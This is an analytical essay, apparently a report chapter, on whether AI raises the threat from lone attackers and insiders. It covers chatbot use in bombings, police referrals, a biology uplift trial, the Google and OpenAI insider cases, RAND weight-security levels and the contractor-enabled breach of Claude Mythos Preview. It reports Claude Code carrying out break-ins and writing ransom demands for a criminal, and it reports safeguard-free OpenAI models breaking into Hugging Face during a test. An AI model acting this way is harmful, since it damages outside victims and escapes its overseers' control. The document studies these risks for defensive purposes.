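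On 1 January 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck full of fireworks exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, was a decorated US Army Special Forces soldier. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that, according to police, he used ChatGPT to research how much explosive he needed, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone without identifying himself. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this a "game changer". OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public and had warned him against illegal activity.

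Livelsberger died. Seven other people had minor injuries and the hotel suffered virtually no damage, according to Fortune (2025). McMahill thought Livelsberger had probably planned something worse, but the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the force. ChatGPT may have saved him some searching, but his bomb was still ineffective. He was also a Special Forces soldier, not the kind of unskilled loner whom AI might turn into a serious threat.

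The bombing in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 was more destructive. Guy Bartkus blew up a car at a fertility clinic, killing himself, injuring other people and destroying the building. He opposed birth because he believed nobody should be brought into existence without their consent. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an unnamed AI chat application showing that in January, almost four months before the attack, Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions.

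Three days after that research, a man named Daniel Park came to stay with him for two weeks. Prosecutors alleged that Park shared his views and had shipped him about 180 pounds of a chemical used in explosives, then later paid for another 90 pounds. They also alleged that the two men ran "experiments" together during the visit. No court had tested these claims when the department published them.

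The chatbot may well have helped Bartkus, but nothing in the public record shows that he would have failed without it. According to prosecutors, he also wasn't working entirely alone. Because a chatbot can explain an explosion but can't supply the chemicals, a seller who refused or reported the orders might have done more to prevent this attack than a chatbot that refused to answer.

A boy who had just turned 14 asked ChatGPT about security at the Sydney Opera House, which he was considering as a target. But Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* reports that he found bomb instructions on the messaging app Telegram. He pleaded guilty to preparing for a terrorist act. The judge found he had no concrete plans and had obtained no materials for a bomb.

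### What the number of cases can tell us

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 public cases in which an attacker or plotter used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, counts more narrowly. Its October 2026 paper, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, identifies at least 11 terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025.

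These counts include attacks that would probably have happened anyway, so AI did not necessarily cause the deaths. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told the Southport Inquiry that the number of cases wasn't surprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. This argument is convenient for OpenAI but partly right. If most people look things up with a chatbot, most attackers will too, and the number of cases will rise even if AI makes no attack deadlier.

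In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects many more attacks that involve AI in some way, but doubts that AI alone will make them more successful. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, grants that a determined person can find most of the information elsewhere, but thinks the important change is that AI makes this faster and easier. He compares a chatbot to a coach because it can answer questions, which a manual can't. A chatbot may also encourage someone who is still hesitating. This seems plausible, but it is harder to measure than whether an answer contains technical details.

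Organised groups use chatbots too. Antonia Jülich of Cambridge University spoke to former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, The Decoder reports. They were enthusiastic about AI, and some said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. But she found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional". One faction used AI to help its fighters copy a motorcycle jump from a film. Eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump.

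Broekaret and Clarke, who write about the Islamic State's use of AI, criticise the common assumption in terrorism research that any new destructive tactic made possible by technology must transform terrorism. Other sceptics point out that terrorists usually prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. Hadley accepts nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion, because an altered open-weight model on a private computer is cheap and simple, and no company can see what its owner asks. His argument is a good reason to expect terrorists to adopt such models, but it leaves open whether the models would make them much more dangerous.

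### One criminal, 17 organisations

The clearest example of one person using AI to do more harm comes from ordinary crime. In an August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped with the break-ins, chose which data to take and wrote the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

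Anthropic concluded that AI had let one person do what would normally take a team. This fits the argument that a lone attacker could use an AI system in place of accomplices. But the harm was theft and extortion, and it grew because the criminal could repeat the same crime against many victims, each of whom suffered a limited loss.

Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which looks for misuse of the company's models, uncovered the operation. The company then banned the accounts, built a classifier to recognise similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities. The criminal had already attacked the 17 organisations by the time monitoring ended the campaign.

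A developer has many chances to notice a long campaign like this one, but far fewer to notice someone who asks a few questions about a weapon and then logs off, even if that person intends much greater harm.

### What monitoring and bans can do

A developer that runs its model as a service can also warn the police. According to the Ukrainian news report *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (Internetua, 2026), OpenAI's systems flagged a 25-year-old investment bank analyst in Florida who had described to ChatGPT a detailed plan to abduct and kill his former girlfriend. The information reached the FBI, and local investigators arrested the man, who had also been stalking her. He pleaded guilty, and the court gave him a suspended sentence, banned him from contacting her or owning weapons and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years. We can't know whether he would have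 killed her, but this is about as good a result as monitoring can produce.

In another case, OpenAI noticed a dangerous user but failed to prevent an attack. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at home and at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her account the previous June because of conversations about gun violence. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) recounts that the company decided not to alert the police, although some employees had urged it to. She also had a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the shooting. Mother Jones reviewed material from her chat history and reports that she repeatedly talked to ChatGPT about building and using firearms until the month of the shooting.

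Someone whose account is banned can open another, so to keep him out the developer must recognise him when he returns. To protect other people, it may also have to alert someone who can visit his home. Fishman told the Southport Inquiry that OpenAI had not seen the credible and imminent planning that its rules required for a police referral. Lawsuits over the shooting make the more serious claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a political strategist, overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies the claims.

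OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that this figure comes from the company itself, which gave no breakdown. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether its threshold for referrals is right without knowing how many of these people were dangerous, or how many dangerous people it missed. A lower threshold would catch more attackers, but police would also receive more reports about people who write violent fiction or have disturbing thoughts they will never act on.

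Monitoring also allows a response short of a ban. OpenAI plans to make ChatGPT more cautious with potentially harmful information when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. The benchmark could not test this kind of protection because each question stood alone.

None of this works when someone downloads a model and runs it at home, so investigators have to rely on other signs, such as purchases, online posts or a report from a worried relative. The largest open models are a partial exception, because most people can't run them at home and have to rent access from a hosting company. Hadley wants these companies to check customers who run altered models at scale.

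Cases involving ChatGPT are easier to document than cases involving an altered open-weight model. A company that stores conversations can hand them to investigators, while a private copy of a model may leave no trace except on its owner's computer. The record of attacks may therefore undercount those that involved altered open-weight models.

### From convenience to mass harm

In the documented cases, AI either gave people a convenient way to get answers that a search engine might also have provided, or let one criminal attack many organisations. Bengio and Bostrom fear that a single person could cause a catastrophe, which would be far worse than any documented case.

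The gap probably matters most in biology, where an attacker would need practical laboratory skills as well as information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners acquire such skills.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

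The five tasks represented stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they used a virus that doesn't cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
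| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main result, but the difference was only one person, which is too small to be meaningful. It did better at growing cells, although the difference was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 task steps the researchers tracked.

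The models did not teach very well. They often suggested wrong DNA sequences or materials, which a beginner can't easily spot. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

### How much the trial can settle

So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison was weak. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant result is therefore poor evidence that AI made no difference.

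The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true figure has a 95 per cent probability of being in that range. At the bottom of the range, AI would reduce the success rate by about a quarter, and at the top it would multiply it by more than two and a half.

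The researchers chose this analysis after the trial rather than registering it in advance, which leaves more room for choices that happen to favour one answer. Other versions of the statistical model, however, gave broadly similar overall estimates. AI probably helped a little, but the trial does not support anything like the hundredfold increase in a lone attacker's chance of success that would make the argument about individuals so alarming.

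That conclusion applies to beginners using the models of mid-2025. UK AISI found that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The trial suggests that better AI test scores don't automatically make people better at laboratory work, but some of the obstacles were errors that newer systems may avoid. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology models that make far fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, and they expect people to get better at drawing useful answers from AI. They warn against treating their result as a worst case. We would need a new trial to find out how much a 2026 model helps.

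The trial was also easier than a real attack because the participants had a laboratory and materials and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A lone attacker would have to get the laboratory and materials and carry out the whole project without attracting attention. The trial did not test whether AI would help him do so.

The trial also did not include trained biologists. Hong and colleagues think experts may benefit more from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. Far fewer people have that training, but a biologist who wanted to cause mass harm would start with a much better chance of success than anyone in the trial.

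## Insiders: the Google conviction and the OpenAI charges

The attackers who asked ChatGPT about explosives used the same service as everyone else. An employee or contractor of an AI company may be able to use a copy of a model that the public never sees, without breaking in. Firewalls and passwords keep strangers out, but they don't stop an engineer from opening a file he uses every week for his job. When he opens it, the company's records look the same whether he plans to fix a bug or sell the file.

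Some of the copies a developer uses internally also have fewer safeguards than anything it releases. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that researchers who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public versions' safeguards. They have good reasons for this, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss without its refusals. In July 2026, OpenAI models running without their usual safeguards in an internal cybersecurity test broke into another company, Hugging Face. No malicious employee directed them, but the incident shows that such copies can harm outsiders.

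A malicious employee could steal a model's weights, or could use a helpful-only version of the model at work to plan an attack. Most of the work on insiders concerns theft.

An insider's motive might be money, a grievance, loyalty to a foreign government or even sympathy for the AI, and he may not have had it when the company hired him. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), an article for the law firm BakerHostetler, describes criminal groups that look for dissatisfied or recently demoted staff on LinkedIn and offer them a share of the proceeds. Some groups place their own people inside companies under false identities.

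### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the evidence at his trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

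Other counts of what he took differ. The Justice Department cited over 500 files when it announced the first charges in 2024, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) repeats a count of about 14,000 pages, of which only 105 contained trade secrets.

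The trade secrets covered the design of Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They included no model weights. Prosecutors said the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, but he would still have had to raise the money and build it, so a lone attacker could do very little with such files.

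Ding wanted the files for a business. From about June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He did not tell Google about either company, according to the prosecutors' account in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

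Google noticed the uploads in December 2023, some 19 months after they began. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* recounts the 2024 indictment, which alleged that Ding had disguised the files before uploading them. When an internal investigator asked him about some uploads, he said he had wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. Prosecutors alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building three times that same week to make it appear that Ding was there. Ding then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google learned that he had presented his company at an investor conference, and the FBI searched his home.

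On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. The trade-secret convictions stand, although Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

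On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He had taken a lower view of Ding's competence less than two weeks earlier in his acquittal ruling, from which Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That description, if fair, offers little reassurance, because the files had left Google more than half a year before anyone there confronted him.

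Ding's lawyers argued at trial that many of Google's employees and contractors could see much of this material. The jury did not accept this as a defence to theft, but the claim may still be accurate. If it is, many other people with access could have done the same.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The OpenAI charges are still allegations. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Company leaders used the room to discuss research and strategy and to hold briefings with government officials. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

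Prosecutors allege that he put the recorder there around 28 September. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* describes their evidence. Security cameras allegedly showed him several times near the room, which he had no permission to enter, and on 5 October allegedly showed him going in and checking behind the television. Later that day staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Investigators also linked him to a chatbot account in his spouse's name that contained questions about building and hiding such equipment.

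Alfozan faces a single charge of using or trying to use an electronic device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, William Pernik, told The National that the allegations seemed wholly out of character, and stressed that Alfozan had not been charged with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026).

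Foreign involvement became the main issue at Alfozan's bail hearings. AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* describes a court filing in which prosecutors alleged that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. He also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, report that his lawyers answered some of this by saying that his wife's right to stay in the United States was about to end and that he would soon become an American citizen. But the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his entire bond, and the judge, Alex Tse, wondered whether Alfozan would be risking anything of his own. Tse refused bail on 19 October.

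By November the case looked less like espionage. Prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse granted bail of $1 million and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Prosecutors could find this material and still have no evidence of theft, since an engineer may have his employer's secrets on a computer without having stolen them. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

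Neither case is known to involve the theft of model weights. Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it has no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about how likely an employee is to steal a model, but better evidence about detection. Google confronted Ding long after most of his uploads. OpenAI found the recorder after about two days, though the 540 recordings suggest that it may not have been the first recorder.

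### Former employees on OpenAI's controls

Several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the company's security told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that staff had complained to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI stored most of its code in one large collection, and anyone with access to it could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The collection's density and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan similarly used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to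 meet its ministers.

Three people added that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often changed these tools without anyone checking whether the changes were safe.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate collections with strict access controls, and that the shared collection does not contain the weights. One person said that in August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

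The complaints come from anonymous sources, and some concern practices that OpenAI says it has changed. But outside evidence supports part of them. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and through those accounts they reached the shared code. Whoever takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access, so giving staff less access also limits what an outsider can steal. Outsiders similarly got into Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. OpenAI's answer about the weights matters most for the danger from a single attacker, and nobody in the report contradicts it.

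### RAND's five security levels

AI companies now discuss how to protect model weights using a scheme from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The study lists 38 ways someone might steal a model's weights and defines five security levels according to the most capable attacker that a company at each level could probably stop.

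| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
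| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders first appear at SL3, alongside criminal gangs of ten people with a million dollars. A single disgruntled employee has neither the people nor the money, but Nevo and colleagues treat his position inside the company as a comparable advantage. A company at SL2 may have respectable defences against ordinary hackers and still be unable to stop one of its own engineers.

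An insider who works for a foreign intelligence service is even harder to stop, because he has a state's money and expertise as well as his own login. Defending against him requires SL4 or SL5. According to the study, SL5 was out of reach at the time and would need years of further work, with help from national security agencies.

### What each measure prevents

The simplest measure is to let fewer people copy the weights. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 employees can copy them, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of successfully stealing them. By the formula used earlier for malicious users, the chance of a theft in any year is about 9.5 per cent. With 50 such employees, it falls to 0.5 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller, because a recruiter who knows who the 50 are will concentrate on them.

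Two-person approval means nobody can copy the weights alone. If the 50 employees are independent and every approver checks properly, a thief needs a corrupt colleague, and the yearly risk falls to roughly one in 80,000. The risk is much higher if busy approvers who have seen many similar requests start approving them out of habit. If they approve one request in ten without checking it, the yearly risk is about 0.05 per cent, some 40 times as high.

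Limiting how fast data can leave the secured computers makes a model's weights harder to steal because the file is so large. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. With a limit of one megabyte a second, sending out the file would take 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. At the same speed, 2,000 pages of documents at 100 kilobytes a page would be gone in under four minutes. Such a limit could therefore protect weights from theft over the network but would do almost nothing to prevent a theft like Ding's. It has no effect on a microphone in a meeting room, and someone who can reach the machines in person might carry the data out on a disk, so the company has to guard the building too.

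Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. Special hardware keeps them encrypted outside a sealed part of the chip and releases the key only to software the developer has approved. An administrator who controls the rest of the machine can't simply read the weights from its memory. This helps against a cloud provider's staff as well as the developer's own. It doesn't protect against someone who can change the approved software, so the developer should require two people for that too.

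Vetting can keep out an applicant with a false identity or an obvious conflict of interest, but it is less useful against someone who changes after joining. Reuters reports that Ding began stealing three years into his job, when a Chinese company was trying to recruit him. Repeated checks might have found his undisclosed business, and McConnell recommends watching for such outside work together with unusual downloads. Vetting can also become suspicion of foreigners, who do much of the research at AI companies. As Pernik says, where someone was born "is not evidence of anything".

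Logs record which account opened or copied a file. They let a company find a thief afterwards, and may deter one who expects to be caught, but they prevent a theft only if someone acts on an alert in time. They also don't prove who was involved, because someone other than the owner may be using an account or badge. Ding's badge was scanned in the building while he was in China.

These measures were not designed mainly to stop an employee who misuses a helpful-only copy without stealing the weights. Limits on outgoing data won't stop him, because a plan for an attack is a short text, and confidential computing won't either, because he has permission to run the model. The company has to restrict who can use these copies, end that access when a project finishes, and monitor what its staff ask for. A safety researcher's requests will often look alarming, so the monitoring needs someone who knows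 what the research is for.

### What the companies claim

Few developers say plainly that they could stop a determined insider. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most capable models, which it said included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. That same month, it had changed its policy so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, roughly those who have lasting access to the systems that handle the weights or are able to get it. The standard still covered other employees. Anthropic was honest about the exclusion, but the people it excluded are the ones best placed to steal a model.

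Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's security levels. It recommended SL2, one level below the level meant to stop insiders, for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction. It recommended higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These recommendations were for models that reach a given capability, so they don't show what security the company has.

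In an October 2026 statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI said that its security programme guards against many kinds of attacker, including insiders, criminal hackers and governments. The statement doesn't specify how capable an insider the company could stop, so a company with very modest defences could make the same claim, and the claim can't be placed on RAND's scale.

### Slower research and fewer people in charge

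Much of the burden of security falls on researchers. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly because it attracts good people and partly because breakthroughs can come from seeing what colleagues are doing. A company that hides every project from everyone not working on it will lose some of these benefits.

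The objection is much stronger for ideas than for weights. Hardly anyone needs to copy the weights to work on a model. Most researchers can send the model requests through an internal service, and those who study its inner workings can run their analysis on the secured machines and take away only the results, much as Shevlane proposed for outside researchers. OpenAI already claims to keep its weights apart from code that many employees can read. Guarding weights most closely is the right priority for limiting the danger from one malicious person, because stolen weights are ready to use and stolen chip designs are not. Helpful-only copies are a harder case, because safety researchers need them and waiting a week for permission may mean finding out a week later that a model is dangerous.

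Strict controls also concentrate power. If only 20 people can run the most capable model without safeguards, those 20 have an advantage over everyone else, and fewer colleagues can notice if they abuse it. The employees who complained about OpenAI's security could do so because they knew how the company worked. Two-person approval restrains the 20 to some extent, but a chief executive may be able to order both people to approve, or change the rule.

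A company can reduce this problem by restricting who may use its unprotected models while letting more people see the records of who has used them. An outside auditor or a committee of the board could review these records, so that the people with access don't supervise themselves. American law requires very little of this so far. Transformer reports that California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but the law sets no minimum standard, and the developers' regular reports to the state are not public. Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good.

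## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted model reached through a contractor

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest language model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at breaking into computers to release to the public. The company gave access to about 50 organisations that could use the model to repair important software. A small group of outsiders also used it from about the first day, with the help of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors.

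### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company's page on the restricted release, describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose skill in cybersecurity comes from its skill with code. A model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find the mistakes in it, which helps both defenders who want to repair the software and attackers who want to break in.

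The software flaws most useful to an attacker are zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Mythos Preview found thousands of them during testing, in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, mentions a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and 271 flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla found and fixed with the model's help.

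The Next Web also recounts that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete exploits in the morning. This matters for the argument about lone attackers because Mythos Preview did the work itself, whereas beginners in the biology trial had to turn a chatbot's advice into laboratory work, and AI probably helped them only a little. But the engineers were professionals at an AI company, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for powerful models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called its promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

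### A simulated attack in 32 steps

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an outside check by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, the kind of exercise OpenAI had used on gpt-oss. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025.

These challenges test one skill at a time, but an attack on a company requires many steps across several machines. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

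Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic charged the organisations it admitted $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so an attempt that used all 100 million would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, which many individuals could pay. An attacker who had a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt and tried five times would have a more than 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures.

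On a well-run network, somebody would probably notice the attack. The simulation had no active defenders or defensive software, and it did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network and an instruction to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

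The AI Security Institute later received a newer version of the model and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version of Mythos Preview. The improvement was probably real, because the newer version also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that network before. The increase on The Last Ones alone could be luck, given so few attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview.

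### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start before attackers had a comparable model. The launch partners were Anthropic and 11 others, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

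The launch partners were to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. Anthropic also committed $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in usage credits. Members sent their requests through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they could use the model without receiving its weights. This was the structured access Shevlane had proposed, limited to a very short list of users.

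Everyone else could only read about the model. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and the tests it had undergone. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published one for a model it wasn't offering commercially.

Anthropic chose the members, and some people disagreed with its choices. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* notes that there was no full public list. It also reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects critical infrastructure in the United States, had no access, although the National Security Agency was already using the model.

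On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was admitting about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. They were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access, but the announcement gave no details of them.

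By then the original members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the slow part. The number of flaws found therefore overstates how much users have been protected so far, because users stay exposed to a flaw until someone fixes it and they install the fix.

### The unauthorised access

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the breach on 21 April, citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The users belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members collected information about unreleased AI models. One worked for an Anthropic contractor and appears to have helped the others get in. The group almost certainly had access, since it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

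The group said it acted out of curiosity. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays that the group used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and not for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment.

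The most detailed later account is *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a 28 April bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC. It reports that there were three intruders, and that Anthropic had revoked their access and reported no other concerns about its access controls. Bloomberg's source had claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The bulletin does not address this claim, though the two accounts are compatible if that access ran through the same vendor. The centre relied on press reports and Anthropic's statements, so the bulletin does not independently confirm either.

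Sources also disagree about the dates. Bloomberg reported that the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, which the AI Security Institute and The Next Web date to 7 April. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, dates the access to "just days after" the release. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, dates it to February but also to the day of the model's debut, so the month is probably a mistake. CAL-CSIC dates the release to 14 April.

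The best-supported date for the start of the group's access is 7 April, which Tech Brew attributes to the group. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, writes that the group still had access when the story came out. If so, it had access for at least two weeks and at most about three.

### Every partner adds people and systems

IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the techniques used in the breach as ordinary and well known, and treats the case as an example of the persistent risk from vendors and contractors. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* calls the breach "embarrassingly unsophisticated". The Next Web attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's own controls and those of a vendor that had access. Anthropic's own systems may have worked as intended, but this group's least protected route to Mythos Preview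 was through the vendor.

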